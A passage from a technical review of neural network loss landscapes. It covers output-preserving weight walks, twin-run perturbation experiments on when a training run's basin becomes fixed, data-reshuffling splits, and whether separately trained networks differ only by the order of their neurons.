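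Flat directions usually turn as the weights change, so the method regularly recomputes them. In the model with output $w_1w_2$ and target 1, a straight step of length 0.1 from $(2,0.5)$ along the flat direction leads to about $(1.903,0.524)$. The output there is 0.998, and gradient descent restores it to 1. Repeating the step and the correction, with the flat direction recomputed each time, moves the weights along the curve $w_2=1/w_1$.

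Walking along the flat directions of the original training loss works less well. Training normally stops while that loss still has a small slope, so even a step in a direction with no curvature can raise it, and the increases add up. In a worst-case test, Huang and colleagues found that such a walk raised the training loss about tenfold in 300 steps. A walk that matched the anchor's outputs kept the training loss within 10% of its original value.

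The walk can also be steered toward a goal, such as making the internal representation as different from the anchor's as possible. The method computes the gradient of that goal and multiplies the gradient's component along each direction by $1/(1+h/\mu)$, where $h$ is the curvature along that direction and $\mu$ is a small threshold. This leaves components along completely flat directions unchanged and shrinks a component along a direction with curvature $9\mu$ to a tenth of its size.

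### Memory networks that stayed where they were

Huang and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. Each network had 64 neurons and 4,611 weights and received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels. It had to output the most recent pulse on each channel, which means storing three bits.

The trained networks stored each of the eight possible combinations of three bits as a stable internal state, and these states formed the corners of a cube. An undirected walk replaced them with a continuous band of states that had eight distinct regions. The internal state kept moving within its region, but most of this movement had no effect on the output, which hardly changed. Walks steered towards a different representation or different internal dynamics went further from the anchor on those measures than the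 undirected walk did, while moving the weights less.

These networks still solved the task almost perfectly, but they behaved differently from the anchor in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a network steered towards different dynamics lost its memory sooner during long gaps without pulses.

Huang and colleagues then resumed ordinary SGD on the memory task for 8,000 steps from the endpoints of three kinds of steered walk. One kind had changed the representation, another had changed the internal dynamics, and the third had driven many neurons' outgoing weights close to zero. For comparison, they ran the same training from the anchor and from random weights.

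When training resumed, the loss fell, but the weights moved only a short distance, far less than in training from random weights. The retrained networks came no closer to the anchor, and the property that each walk had changed stayed changed, so the networks returned to neither the old weights nor the old representation. Each walk had reached its endpoint through a connected region of low loss, but that path may bend, so it doesn't show that the anchor and the retrained network are linearly connected.

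The walks allowed a training loss of up to 0.01, while the original training had continued until the loss was below 0.00005, so SGD could still reduce the loss when training resumed. It removed at least part of this excess without returning to the anchor, much as gradient descent removes the part of a perturbation that lies along steep directions and leaves the part along flat ones.

### A vision transformer with a different representation

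Huang and colleagues used the same method to change the representation of a much larger network, a vision transformer with 22 million weights that classifies images by dividing them into patches. They kept its outputs nearly fixed on 512 photographs while changing its weights to lower the highest CKA between any of its layers and any layer of the original.

The final weights differed from the original ones by only 1.3% of the original weight vector's length, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell by less than one percentage point. But the new representation had a lower CKA similarity to the original than the representations of seven other trained models and even an untrained vision transformer did.

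Steering a network to lower one score could exploit a weakness in that score. However, a second score, which compares which images are nearest neighbours in each network, also fell substantially, even though the walk was not designed to lower it. Both scores also fell on photographs that were not used in the walk.

Huang and colleagues added random noise to the original weights to rule out ordinary damage as the cause of the drop in CKA. Noise that lowered accuracy as much as the walk did left CKA above 0.98. Even when noise reduced accuracy to chance, CKA stayed well above the level the walk had reached. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how much nearby networks can differ internally, because it almost never points in the few directions that change the representation most.

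The new network also made many of the same mistakes as the original, on ImageNet and on three altered versions of it. It generally agreed with the original at least as well as networks made by repeating the last stage of training with a different random seed did. Huang and colleagues retrained only the memory networks, so this experiment shows that a very different representation exists close to the original weights, but it doesn't show whether SGD would preserve that representation.

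### Why one group of networks returned and the other did not

The two retraining experiments differ in many ways at once, and no one has yet varied these differences one at a time.

| | Di Carlo and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Wide ResNet image classifier | Recurrent network with 4,611 weights |
| Training loss | Cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 | Square loss on a memory task |
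| Starting point | Inside a path between two solutions | End of a steered walk from one solution |
| Movement allowed | Along the path only | Any direction |
| Curvature between the two points | Rose away from the solutions | Not measured for these networks |
| Result | Return to the nearest end | No approach to the original |

Confinement to the path is the best-supported explanation, because Di Carlo and colleagues partly tested it and found that SGD did not follow the path back to a solution without confinement. Their path-finding method lowers the loss at right angles to the path but ignores curvature, so the path may not follow the flattest route. If the logarithm of the curvature falls three times as steeply to one side as it does along the path, an unconfined network in the simple model moves three units sideways for every unit it moves towards the end of the path. The confined experiment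 shows that noise pushes the network along the path, but not where an unconfined network would end up.

Even on the path, the networks moved to whichever solution was nearer rather than returning to a place they had previously occupied, so one that started beyond the middle would go to the other end. The force depends on the curvature around the network, not on the network's past positions.

The memory networks may have stayed in place because their SGD noise was weaker. Di Carlo and colleagues varied the batch size only in their own classifiers, so this explanation of the difference remains a hypothesis. Under the square loss, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, and the memory task has exact labels, so the noise shrinks as the network fits them. If retraining lowered the loss from 0.01 to 0.00005, the typical error would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.007, and both the variance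 of the SGD noise and the entropic force would have fallen by a factor of about 200. Adding random errors to the labels during retraining would test this.

The architecture may also matter, although Xu and colleagues found that label noise affected curvature in recurrent networks too. One possible reason for a difference is batch normalization, which Wide ResNets normally use. With it, halving a layer's weights leaves the output unchanged but makes the curvature four times larger. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, the weight vector is about 30% shorter, which alone would double the curvature. The paths in the experiment are not straight, but some of the rise in curvature could still come from shorter weight vectors. In the memory network, rescaling the neurons' weights changes their output because they use tanh, which maps any number to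 between −1 and 1.

Huang and colleagues' result rules out a quick return, but 8,000 steps may also have been too few to reveal a slow drift. In Li and colleagues' analysis, drift along a valley takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That is 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.02, which Di Carlo and colleagues used in several runs, but a million at 0.001.

It is also unclear whether any force pulled the memory networks back towards the anchor. An entropic force of the kind Di Carlo and colleagues describe would do so only if the curvature in the steep directions fell along the way back. Huang and colleagues measured curvature along their walks in small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, and found that it was higher for tasks with more classes and lower for wider networks. But they measured it along the flat directions in which they moved the weights,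 while the force depends on how curvature changes in the steep directions.

A direct test would displace an image classifier with their method, measure the steep curvatures at its old and new positions, and then resume SGD without confinement at several batch sizes. If noise causes the return, networks displaced to places with higher curvature should move back faster with smaller batches, and networks displaced to equally flat places should not move back.

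## When in training the outcome becomes fixed: twin runs with one controlled perturbation

In most of the experiments so far, the network was already in a basin when the experimenter perturbed it. Perturbing it at different points earlier in training shows when the basin becomes fixed. If a small change at step 100 leads to a different basin and the same change at step 10,000 doesn't, the outcome became fixed somewhere between those two steps.

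### Early signs of sensitivity

*Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (Kolen and Pollack, 1990) mapped where training led from neighbouring starting points. The networks had two hidden neurons and nine weights. For the logical function OR, Kolen and Pollack varied two of the weights over a grid of 40,000 starting points, trained from each for up to 200 epochs, and sorted the final networks by the signs of their weights. They found 37 different sign patterns. When they zoomed in on the boundaries between starting points that led to different patterns, they found further boundaries, even when neighbouring points were only 0.000016 apart.

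The count of 37 is higher than the number of distinct solutions, because swapping the two neurons can change the pattern of signs without changing the outputs, and because some networks had not converged after 200 epochs.

Larger networks are also sensitive to small changes in their initial weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one initial weight by the smallest amount a computer can store. The test accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three.

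Both networks reached about 90% accuracy but classified some test images differently. Across 100 runs that differed only by this tiny change, two networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average, about half the maximum possible at that accuracy. Networks that started from completely different random weights disagreed on 10.7%. In a linear classifier, whose loss is convex, the same change altered no test predictions.

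In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tested how much noise a network tolerates early in training. They pruned ResNet-20 networks, reset the remaining weights to their values at step 500 or step 2,000 of the original training, added Gaussian noise and trained to the end. From step 500, accuracy fell to that of networks restarted from step 0 once the noise reached 0.5 to 1 times the spread of the initial weights. From step 2,000, accuracy held up well with noise equal to the full spread. These accuracy results don't show which basin the networks reached.

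In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) measured the distance between copies of a network throughout training. The network had 83 weights, classified iris flowers from four measurements, and was trained by full-batch gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.01, copies whose initial weights differed by at most one part in a hundred million drifted apart irregularly, although their losses stayed practically identical.

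When they perturbed the network after 4,000 epochs instead, the distance usually stayed level or shrank. Often it dropped sharply and then decayed very slowly, as expected if the remaining difference lay along flat directions. Occasionally the distance grew, so the loss around those networks can't have been convex everywhere.

### One perturbation and no other difference

Kwok and colleagues combined these ideas in an experiment that can test any moment in training:

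1. Train a network up to step $t$.
2. Copy it and add a perturbation of a chosen size to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches, in the same order and with the same random alterations to the images.
4. Compare the final networks by distance, loss barrier, barrier after reordering the neurons, and CKA.

They also made the hardware compute deterministically, because graphics processors can otherwise round the same calculation differently each time. Without a perturbation, the twins ended up identical, so any final difference must come from the perturbation in the second step.

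In an ordinary pair of runs, each copy sees different batches from step $t$ onwards. If the copies split at step 125 of 25,000, they then receive 24,875 small disturbances, and nobody can tell which of them separated the runs. The size of these disturbances also depends on the SGD noise, whereas a single deliberate perturbation can be much smaller or larger. When Kwok and colleagues scaled the perturbation to match one step of SGD noise, it produced lower barriers than training on different batches from that point on. Their method therefore gives a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training.

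The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation is the gradient on a newly drawn batch, rescaled to the chosen size, and amounts to one extra training step on different data. A Gaussian perturbation is random noise drawn from the same distribution as the initial weights, so it points in no particular direction. Both are sized relative to the initial weights.

### When the basin becomes fixed

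In their standard setting, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, or 64 epochs. At the start of training, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to leave a large barrier between the final networks. Changing one of the roughly one million weights by the same relative amount (about 0.000008 for a weight of 0.08) had the same effect. This change is well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware, so two networks trained from the same weights on the same batches can still end up in different basins.

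This sensitivity fades quickly. After 0.5% of training (125 steps, or a third of the first epoch), the same perturbations left much smaller barriers. After half of training, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier.

Some of the later increase in stability may reflect the training schedule. A network perturbed halfway through has fewer steps left in which to move away from its twin, and those steps are smaller because the learning rate falls steadily after its initial rise. But the schedule can't explain the early increase, because the networks became more stable during the first 500 steps, when the rising learning rate was making their steps larger.

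At the start of training, the direction of the perturbation matters little, because Gaussian and batch perturbations both leave high barriers. Later, networks tolerate Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size, probably because random noise lies mostly along flat directions, while gradients concentrate in the steepest ones. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos cite earlier evidence that gradients concentrate this way after the first phase of training.

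Networks in the same basin can still give different answers, so the basin can become fixed long before the outputs do. Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with the basin becoming fixed this early, but may be compatible with it. They trained copies of their ResNet identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then introduced random differences, and the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the differences were there from the start. But they let the differences continue until the end of training, and they measured the spread in accuracy rather than the barrier.

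### Whether the twins differ only in the order of their neurons

Two networks can have a barrier between them just because their neurons are ordered differently. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by reordering the neurons of one ResNet-20 twin to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's, but this did not lower the barriers.

A suitable order of the neurons could still exist, since the algorithm can miss the best match, but Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely. The same algorithm partly removes the barriers between networks that start from different random weights, where the neurons have no common order. If a match existed between twins that shared all their initial weights, it would be odd for the algorithm to miss it completely.

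CKA gives separate evidence because it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. Twins with higher barriers also had less similar representations near the output, and averaging the outputs of less similar twins gave higher test accuracy. Neither pattern would appear if the twins were the same network with its neurons shuffled. For the vision transformers and language models in the study, the algorithm found no order other than the original, so the reordering test adds little for those models.

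### Training settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training settings. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2% made the networks more stable. Replacing ResNet-20 with a wider, shallower ResNet-8 with a similar number of weights improved stability more than any other single change. Combining the two helped further, but perturbations at the start of training still led to barriers between the twin networks. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD.

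Kwok and colleagues report contradictory effects of batch size and weight decay on stability. In the main text and conference poster, larger batches increase stability and weight decay reduces it. In an appendix, they report the opposite for both and offer an explanation for each. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study can't support a claim in either direction.

Comparing batch sizes is difficult because a perturbation at the same fraction of training came after fewer steps but more data in the runs with batches of 512. Those runs lasted 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so 0.5% of training was 50 steps and 25,600 images, compared with 125 steps and 16,000 images in the standard runs.

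Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can have low barriers even when trained separately. Their networks were far wider than this ResNet-8, but width could still lower the barrier somewhat here without making the twins more alike.

### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning pretrained image classifiers is more stable than training from random weights, as one would expect, since a pretrained network has already passed through the sensitive early phase. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from the final pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers of at most 0.01. Barriers were more like those of ordinary training when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining. Fine-tuning was more stable from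 CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than in the other direction.

The twins' weights still moved far apart. The following results are for perturbations at the very start of fine-tuning from the final CIFAR-100 checkpoint.

| Size of perturbation | Final distance between twins | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

A perturbation a thousand times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. Delaying the perturbation until 10% of the way through fine-tuning reduced the distance only to about 38. Pretraining had therefore fixed the basin but not the position within it, and even a tiny perturbation sent the twins to different points. Their representations can also differ, since even twins with no barrier between them had a CKA below 1.

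Longer pretraining did not always help. Besides ResNet-50, Kwok and colleagues tested vision transformers, MultiBERT (retrained versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words) and OLMo-1B (a language model with about a billion weights).

| Model | Fine-tuning task | Pretraining compared | Effect of more pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | From 0.24% to 100% of 75,000 steps | More stable |
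| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | Without and with an extra stage on ImageNet | Barriers about ten times higher |
| MultiBERT | Five language tasks | 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps | Mixed; highest barriers at 2 million steps on two tasks |
| OLMo-1B | GSM8K | 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens | Less stable |

In all of these models, earlier or larger perturbations during fine-tuning tended to leave higher barriers. The longest pretraining gave the highest barriers on two MultiBERT tasks, QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (which asks whether one sentence follows from another).

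Kwok and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoints had overfitted their pretraining data and become brittle, in line with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes language models more sensitive to noise. They note as evidence that before fine-tuning, the final MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate on QNLI (44%) than the earlier ones (52% and 54%). But QNLI has two possible answers and the models had not yet trained on it, so all three figures are close to chance. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91% compared with 89% and 84%, so longer pretraining made the basin less predictable here without making the model worse at the task.

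Distance is also a poor proxy for the barrier in these models. ResNet-20 twins that were farther apart tended to have higher barriers between them, but on QNLI distance and barrier height were almost unrelated.

### The comparison with chaos

Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the butterfly effect, after the idea that a tiny disturbance in the air can change the weather weeks later. In a chaotic system, a small difference between two starting points grows exponentially on average:

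$$d(t)\approx d(0)\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

A small starting difference grows exponentially at a positive rate $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent. During this growth, a difference that starts ten times larger stays ten times larger. Eventually the difference becomes as large as the system allows and stops growing.

The ResNet-20 twins did not diverge the way chaotic systems do. Neither the distance nor the barrier between them grew exponentially during training, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were almost indistinguishable. Chaotic systems also stay sensitive to small disturbances, which affect a weather forecast whatever day it starts, whereas a network's choice of basin soon becomes much less sensitive to them.

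A small difference between two runs grows in directions where the loss curves downward, and in directions too steep for the learning rate. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos cite measurements in which the loss curved strongly downward in some directions at the start of training, but quickly became much less so. This would limit the growth caused by downward curvature to a short early period. This is only a plausible explanation, and Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

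The difference between twin runs can grow exponentially in small networks trained at high learning rates. When Danovski and colleagues raised the learning rate on the iris task from 0.01 to 1, they measured an average exponent of 0.33 per step, enough to multiply a difference by a hundred million in about 56 steps. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies nearly doubled at each step for about 30 steps, then levelled off. They found no exponential phase at low learning rates. Both groups used full-batch gradient descent, so SGD noise did not contribute to the growth.

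A short burst of exponential growth at the start of training would be easy to miss in a longer run. A difference that doubles at every step grows about 10,000-fold in 13 steps, which is 0.05% of a run of 25,000. Twins with different initial perturbations would soon be about equally far apart, which would resemble the curves that Kwok and colleagues found. Their result rules out steady exponential growth throughout training, but not a short burst at the beginning.

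Two runs can move apart exponentially for a time without the system being chaotic. The one-weight loss from the discussion of weight decay, $\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2$, has a ridge at 0 between its minima at 1 and −1. Two runs that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001 move apart exponentially at first, and after about 10 time units they are close to opposite minima, where they stay. At the start, a change of just over 0.0001 is enough to send the first run to the other minimum. After five time units its weight is about 0.015, so the change has to be about 150 times larger, and near the minimum it has to be about 1. As in the ResNet-20 experiment, a tiny perturbation can change the outcome early on but only a large one can later, even though this system is not chaotic.

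The same loss produces chaos when the learning rate is high enough. The curvature at both minima is 2, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 1. Jiménez-González and colleagues show that at higher rates the weight cycles between a few values, and at still higher rates it moves chaotically. So the learning rate can determine whether early sensitivity comes from a ridge or from chaos.

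Kolen and Pollack pointed out that intricate boundaries between outcomes don't require chaos. Their example was a pendulum driven by a regular push, which can have such boundaries even when its motion settles down. More recent work also finds intricate boundaries, at least for large steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports fractal patterns in how the final loss of a three-layer ReLU network depends on its initial weights. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) argues that the starting points for different outcomes can be so finely mixed that nobody can predict the result of training. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* (Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, 2022) makes the stronger claim that SGD training is inherently chaotic, and connects the chaos to the curvature of the loss.

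### Sensitive periods in language-model pretraining

Small language models can remain sensitive to small perturbations well into pretraining. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps with AdamW. At various checkpoints, they copied the model, added a perturbation with a nominal size of 0.00001 to the copy, and trained both versions on the same batches.

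After a perturbation at step 2,000, the twin runs predicted a different most likely next token in 35.7% of cases 200 steps later, although their losses were nearly equal. On a sample of 200 questions about everyday physical situations, they gave different answers to 28, yet both scored 56.0%. Less than 1% of the texts they generated were identical. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none of the 200 answers.

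In many of the altered predictions, the top tokens had nearly equal probabilities, so a slight shift was enough to put a different one first. Such a shift barely affects the average loss, so the twins look more different when compared by their most likely tokens than by their losses. In generated text, however, one changed token alters the context for everything after it.

The result depended on the optimizer's state as well as the weights. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and Liu and colleagues found that perturbing either average had about as much effect as perturbing the weights. Restoring a network's exact weights therefore doesn't restore its future training path unless the optimizer's averages are restored too.

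The timing of the sensitive period varied across three training runs with different random seeds. Liu and colleagues picked the checkpoints at steps 1,500, 2,000 and 3,500 as the most sensitive in their runs, though the one at step 3,500 was much less sensitive than the other two. When they continued pretraining a version of OLMo with 1.5 billion weights, perturbations changed only about 2% of the next-token predictions after 1,000 steps, but more than a third of the generated texts still differed.

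At step 2,000 the small model was 40% of the way through training, far later than when the ResNet-20 twins became stable. But Liu and colleagues did not measure the loss barrier, so their twins may have been in the same basin all along, as the fine-tuned ResNet-50 twins were despite moving far apart.

The learning rate may also explain the model's stability at step 4,000 better than anything the network had settled on. Across ten checkpoints, the learning rate correlated at 0.98 with how far the twins' updates differed 200 steps later, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed to find vulnerable checkpoints. Perturbing the model at step 4,000 and then training both versions at the learning rate used at step 2,000 would distinguish between the two explanations.

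## Repeating training with the data reshuffled

Ordinary training runs differ by much more than one small perturbation. They use different batches throughout, and for image classifiers the random crops and reflections usually differ too. Whether two runs reach the same basin depends largely on how many training steps they shared before their data orders diverged.

### Sharing the start of training

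Frankle and colleagues introduced the test that most later work uses. They trained one network for $k$ steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They called the network stable from step $k$ if the barrier between the final copies was below their 2% limit. For each $k$, they averaged nine comparisons, three for each of three sets of initial weights.

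| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 (about epoch 3) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 (about epoch 5) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

When the copies split at the start of training, only LeNet, a small early image classifier, passed the test. For the other four networks, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, although the copies had started from identical weights. The two ImageNet classifiers took far longer to settle than the CIFAR-10 ones.

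The figures in the table are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split point that Frankle and colleagues tried. A pair of networks can therefore be stable on test images while a barrier remains between them on the training images.

Copies that split later have less training left in which to move apart, and this alone could make them look stable. To test this, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the split and trained both copies for a full-length run. This made no visible difference to the barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. So the shorter remaining training can't explain why these networks stabilize, and it probably doesn't explain the early stabilization after a single perturbation either.

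Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran the same test in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with full-length runs after the split. The barrier came close to zero when the split was two to five epochs into training, and they place the choice of basin within the first two to three epochs. The pattern was the same at a constant learning rate, so scheduled drops in the learning rate don't cause it.

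Fort and colleagues also measured how quickly the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights change during training. If these gradients never changed, the network would be linear in its weights. The usual losses would then be convex, and no barrier could separate two runs. They found that the gradients change rapidly during the first few epochs and then slowly, at a steady rate.

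This suggests that the basin becomes fixed once training is nearly linear, but the timing doesn't fit well. Fort and colleagues froze the gradients partway through training and trained the resulting linear model instead. It matched the full network only if they froze the gradients 15% to 45% of the way through training, long after the basin is fixed.

### The same order with different data

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) kept the order of the classes fixed and varied the images instead. They started two copies of a network from the same weights and trained them on separate halves of a dataset, matched so that when one copy saw a dog, for example, the other saw a different dog.

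With batches of 32 images, this was enough to separate most of the deep networks they tried, while networks with a single hidden layer stayed connected. Hepburn and colleagues treat the difference in data as one more source of gradient noise. They use an earlier formula for the strength of SGD noise,

$$g=\eta\left(\frac NB-1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of training examples and $B$ the batch size. With 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, $g$ is 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.023 for batches of 1,024.

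Consistent with the formula, larger batches and lower learning rates reduced the barriers, and ResNets trained on separate halves of MNIST eventually became connected. Deeper ResNets were less stable under the same settings. But for ResNets and VGGs, larger batches and lower learning rates also left the training loss higher, so some of the copies may have stayed in one basin only because they had trained less and moved less far from their shared starting point.

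The mix of classes in the training data affected ResNets more than the order of the data. Hepburn and colleagues trained one copy on 20% of the images from five classes and 80% of those from the other five, and trained the second copy on the rest. The resulting ResNets had a barrier between them, but ResNets trained on balanced halves did not, even when the two copies also saw their data in different orders.

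Some of their results show that a barrier does not always appear in the test loss. For one network with three hidden layers, the loss on test images showed no barrier between the copies, but accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points along the line between them. These networks had overfitted, so their test loss was high at both ends of the line. In a related comparison of networks trained from different initial weights, the training loss had a clear peak where the test loss was flat.

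### Many networks in one basin

Two networks with no barrier between them need not share a convex basin, as in the L-shaped valley. Yunis (2026) tested larger groups of networks in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. In experiments first published with colleagues in 2022, Yunis split one training run into many branches, trained each on its own data order, and took random weighted averages of all the final networks.

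If the copies split after an early phase of training, these averages almost always had a lower loss than the nearest of the final networks. Randomly displacing the final networks almost always raised the loss. In one case, more than 300 copies of LeNet spread out in as many dimensions as their number allowed, and they were about as far from one another as from the point where they had split. These results are much better evidence for a broad, bowl-like region than a zero barrier between two networks is.

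Local curvature did not reveal the point from which all branches would end up in one region. The loss curved slightly downward in some directions throughout training, by an amount that did not change noticeably at that point. Along the line between two possible next steps of SGD, the loss looked convex for nearly the whole run. The split test therefore detects something that these local measurements do not.

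The connected networks shared a small number of the leading singular vectors of their weight matrices, which are the directions that each matrix amplifies most. Networks without a shared early phase had none in common, even when Yunis gave them the same data order after the split. A shared start thus mattered more than a shared data order later on, both for the basin and for these directions.

### One basin, different answers

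Yunis also measured how much connected networks agree by counting the training examples that every network from one split classified correctly. For networks that did not fit the training data perfectly, this count was well below the number that a single network classified correctly. The count was even lower when it included all networks from several separate basins.

The first comparison shows that the networks in one basin do not all compute the same function. The second is less informative, because the count can only shrink as more networks are added. If three basins each held five networks that were 90% accurate and made independent mistakes, all five networks in a basin would be right on 59% of the examples, and all 15 would be right on 21%, even though the basin made no difference. A fair comparison needs equal numbers of networks within and across basins.

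Fort and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pairs of networks. They divided the share of test images on which two networks disagreed by the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For two ten-class classifiers that each have an 8% error rate, the expected share is about 15%. The final copies disagreed less when they were split later, but only up to an early point in training. With a constant learning rate, splitting them after that point did not reduce the disagreement further.

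Hepburn and colleagues measured how often two networks gave the same wrong answer. ResNets in the same basin did so on 19.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10.5% for ResNets trained from different initial weights. Combining the predictions of several networks gave 72.2% accuracy when they were in the same basin and 78.2% when they started from different weights, since shared mistakes don't cancel out.

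These numbers probably exaggerate the effect of sharing a basin. Hepburn and colleagues built the same-basin group from networks on the line between two trained ones, and such networks are bound to be more alike than networks trained separately. The two groups also differ in whether their members had the same initial weights, so the initial weights could also have contributed to the result.

Two very wide networks can have no barrier between them because the midpoint combines their two different functions. Ito and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two separately trained wide networks gave almost the same outputs, up to a scaling factor, as averaging the networks' outputs. The averaged network is accurate because it acts like an ensemble of the two, so it doesn't have to resemble either one.

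### Unfamiliar inputs

Two runs can disagree even if neither is better. Suppose two networks disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 test images, and exactly one of them is right on 800 of those. If each network is equally likely to be the right one, their accuracies will typically differ by only $\sqrt{800}\approx28$ images, or 0.28 percentage points. On a much larger test set, the difference in percentage points would be nearly zero. This kind of variation doesn't matter if the only concern is average accuracy on data similar to the training data.

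Differences between runs can be systematic on unfamiliar inputs. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The copies for each task differed only in their random seed, which set both the data order and the initial weights of a small new output layer, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

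In one task, MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It can do well by answering yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The lawyer paid the judge" and "The judge paid the lawyer". Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set of such pairs to rank the models, then measured the loss on ordinary MNLI sentences along the lines between the five best and the five worst.

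The best models were connected to one another, as were the worst, but a clear barrier separated the two groups. How a model handled the unfamiliar sentences was therefore related to where its weights lay in the loss surface for familiar ones.

The ordinary barrier between two models can be zero even when a ridge separates two basins on the line between them. Suppose the loss along the line starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2, rises to 0.4, falls to 0.2 again and ends at 0.5. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5, but a ridge 0.2 high separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore grouped the models by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier between any two points on the line.

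The models fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar, but they also tended to use a shortcut, accepting any complete phrase from the first sentence as true. From "If the judge slept, the lawyer left", a model using this shortcut would conclude that the judge slept. Neither cluster was better on every kind of unfamiliar sentence.

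Cluster membership predicted performance on the word-overlap test much better than the sharpness of the minimum did. A second task, recognizing duplicate questions, produced similar clusters. On this task, Juneja and colleagues also followed the models during fine-tuning. Some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of their own cluster moved further into it, so more fine-tuning would probably not have changed their strategy.

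The clusters performed differently on familiar data as well as on unusual inputs, so they are not equally good solutions. The result also limits what one can conclude from image classifiers. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights ended in one basin, but shared pretraining did not guarantee this for BERT.

### Whether separate runs differ only in the order of their neurons

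Runs from different random weights almost always have a high barrier between them at ordinary widths. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most of these barriers exist only because the neurons are ordered differently in each network. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, the neurons of SGD solutions can be reordered so that no barrier remains. Separate runs would then reach the same basin up to permutation symmetry. They tried to refute the conjecture experimentally and could not.

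*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of this idea. In the weaker version, any two networks have some reordering that connects them. In the stronger version, each network has a single reordering that connects it to all the others at once. Suppose networks B and C can each be reordered to connect to A, but have a barrier between them in those orders. The weaker version could still hold, because some other reordering might connect B and C. Only the stronger version would put all the networks in one basin, but most experiments test pairs.

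*Git Re-Basin* supplied the best-known evidence. One of its algorithms pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same images. A second pairs neurons with similar weights, which requires no data. Reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, and finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so the second algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to minutes. A third, much slower algorithm adjusts the order to directly lower the loss at the midpoint.

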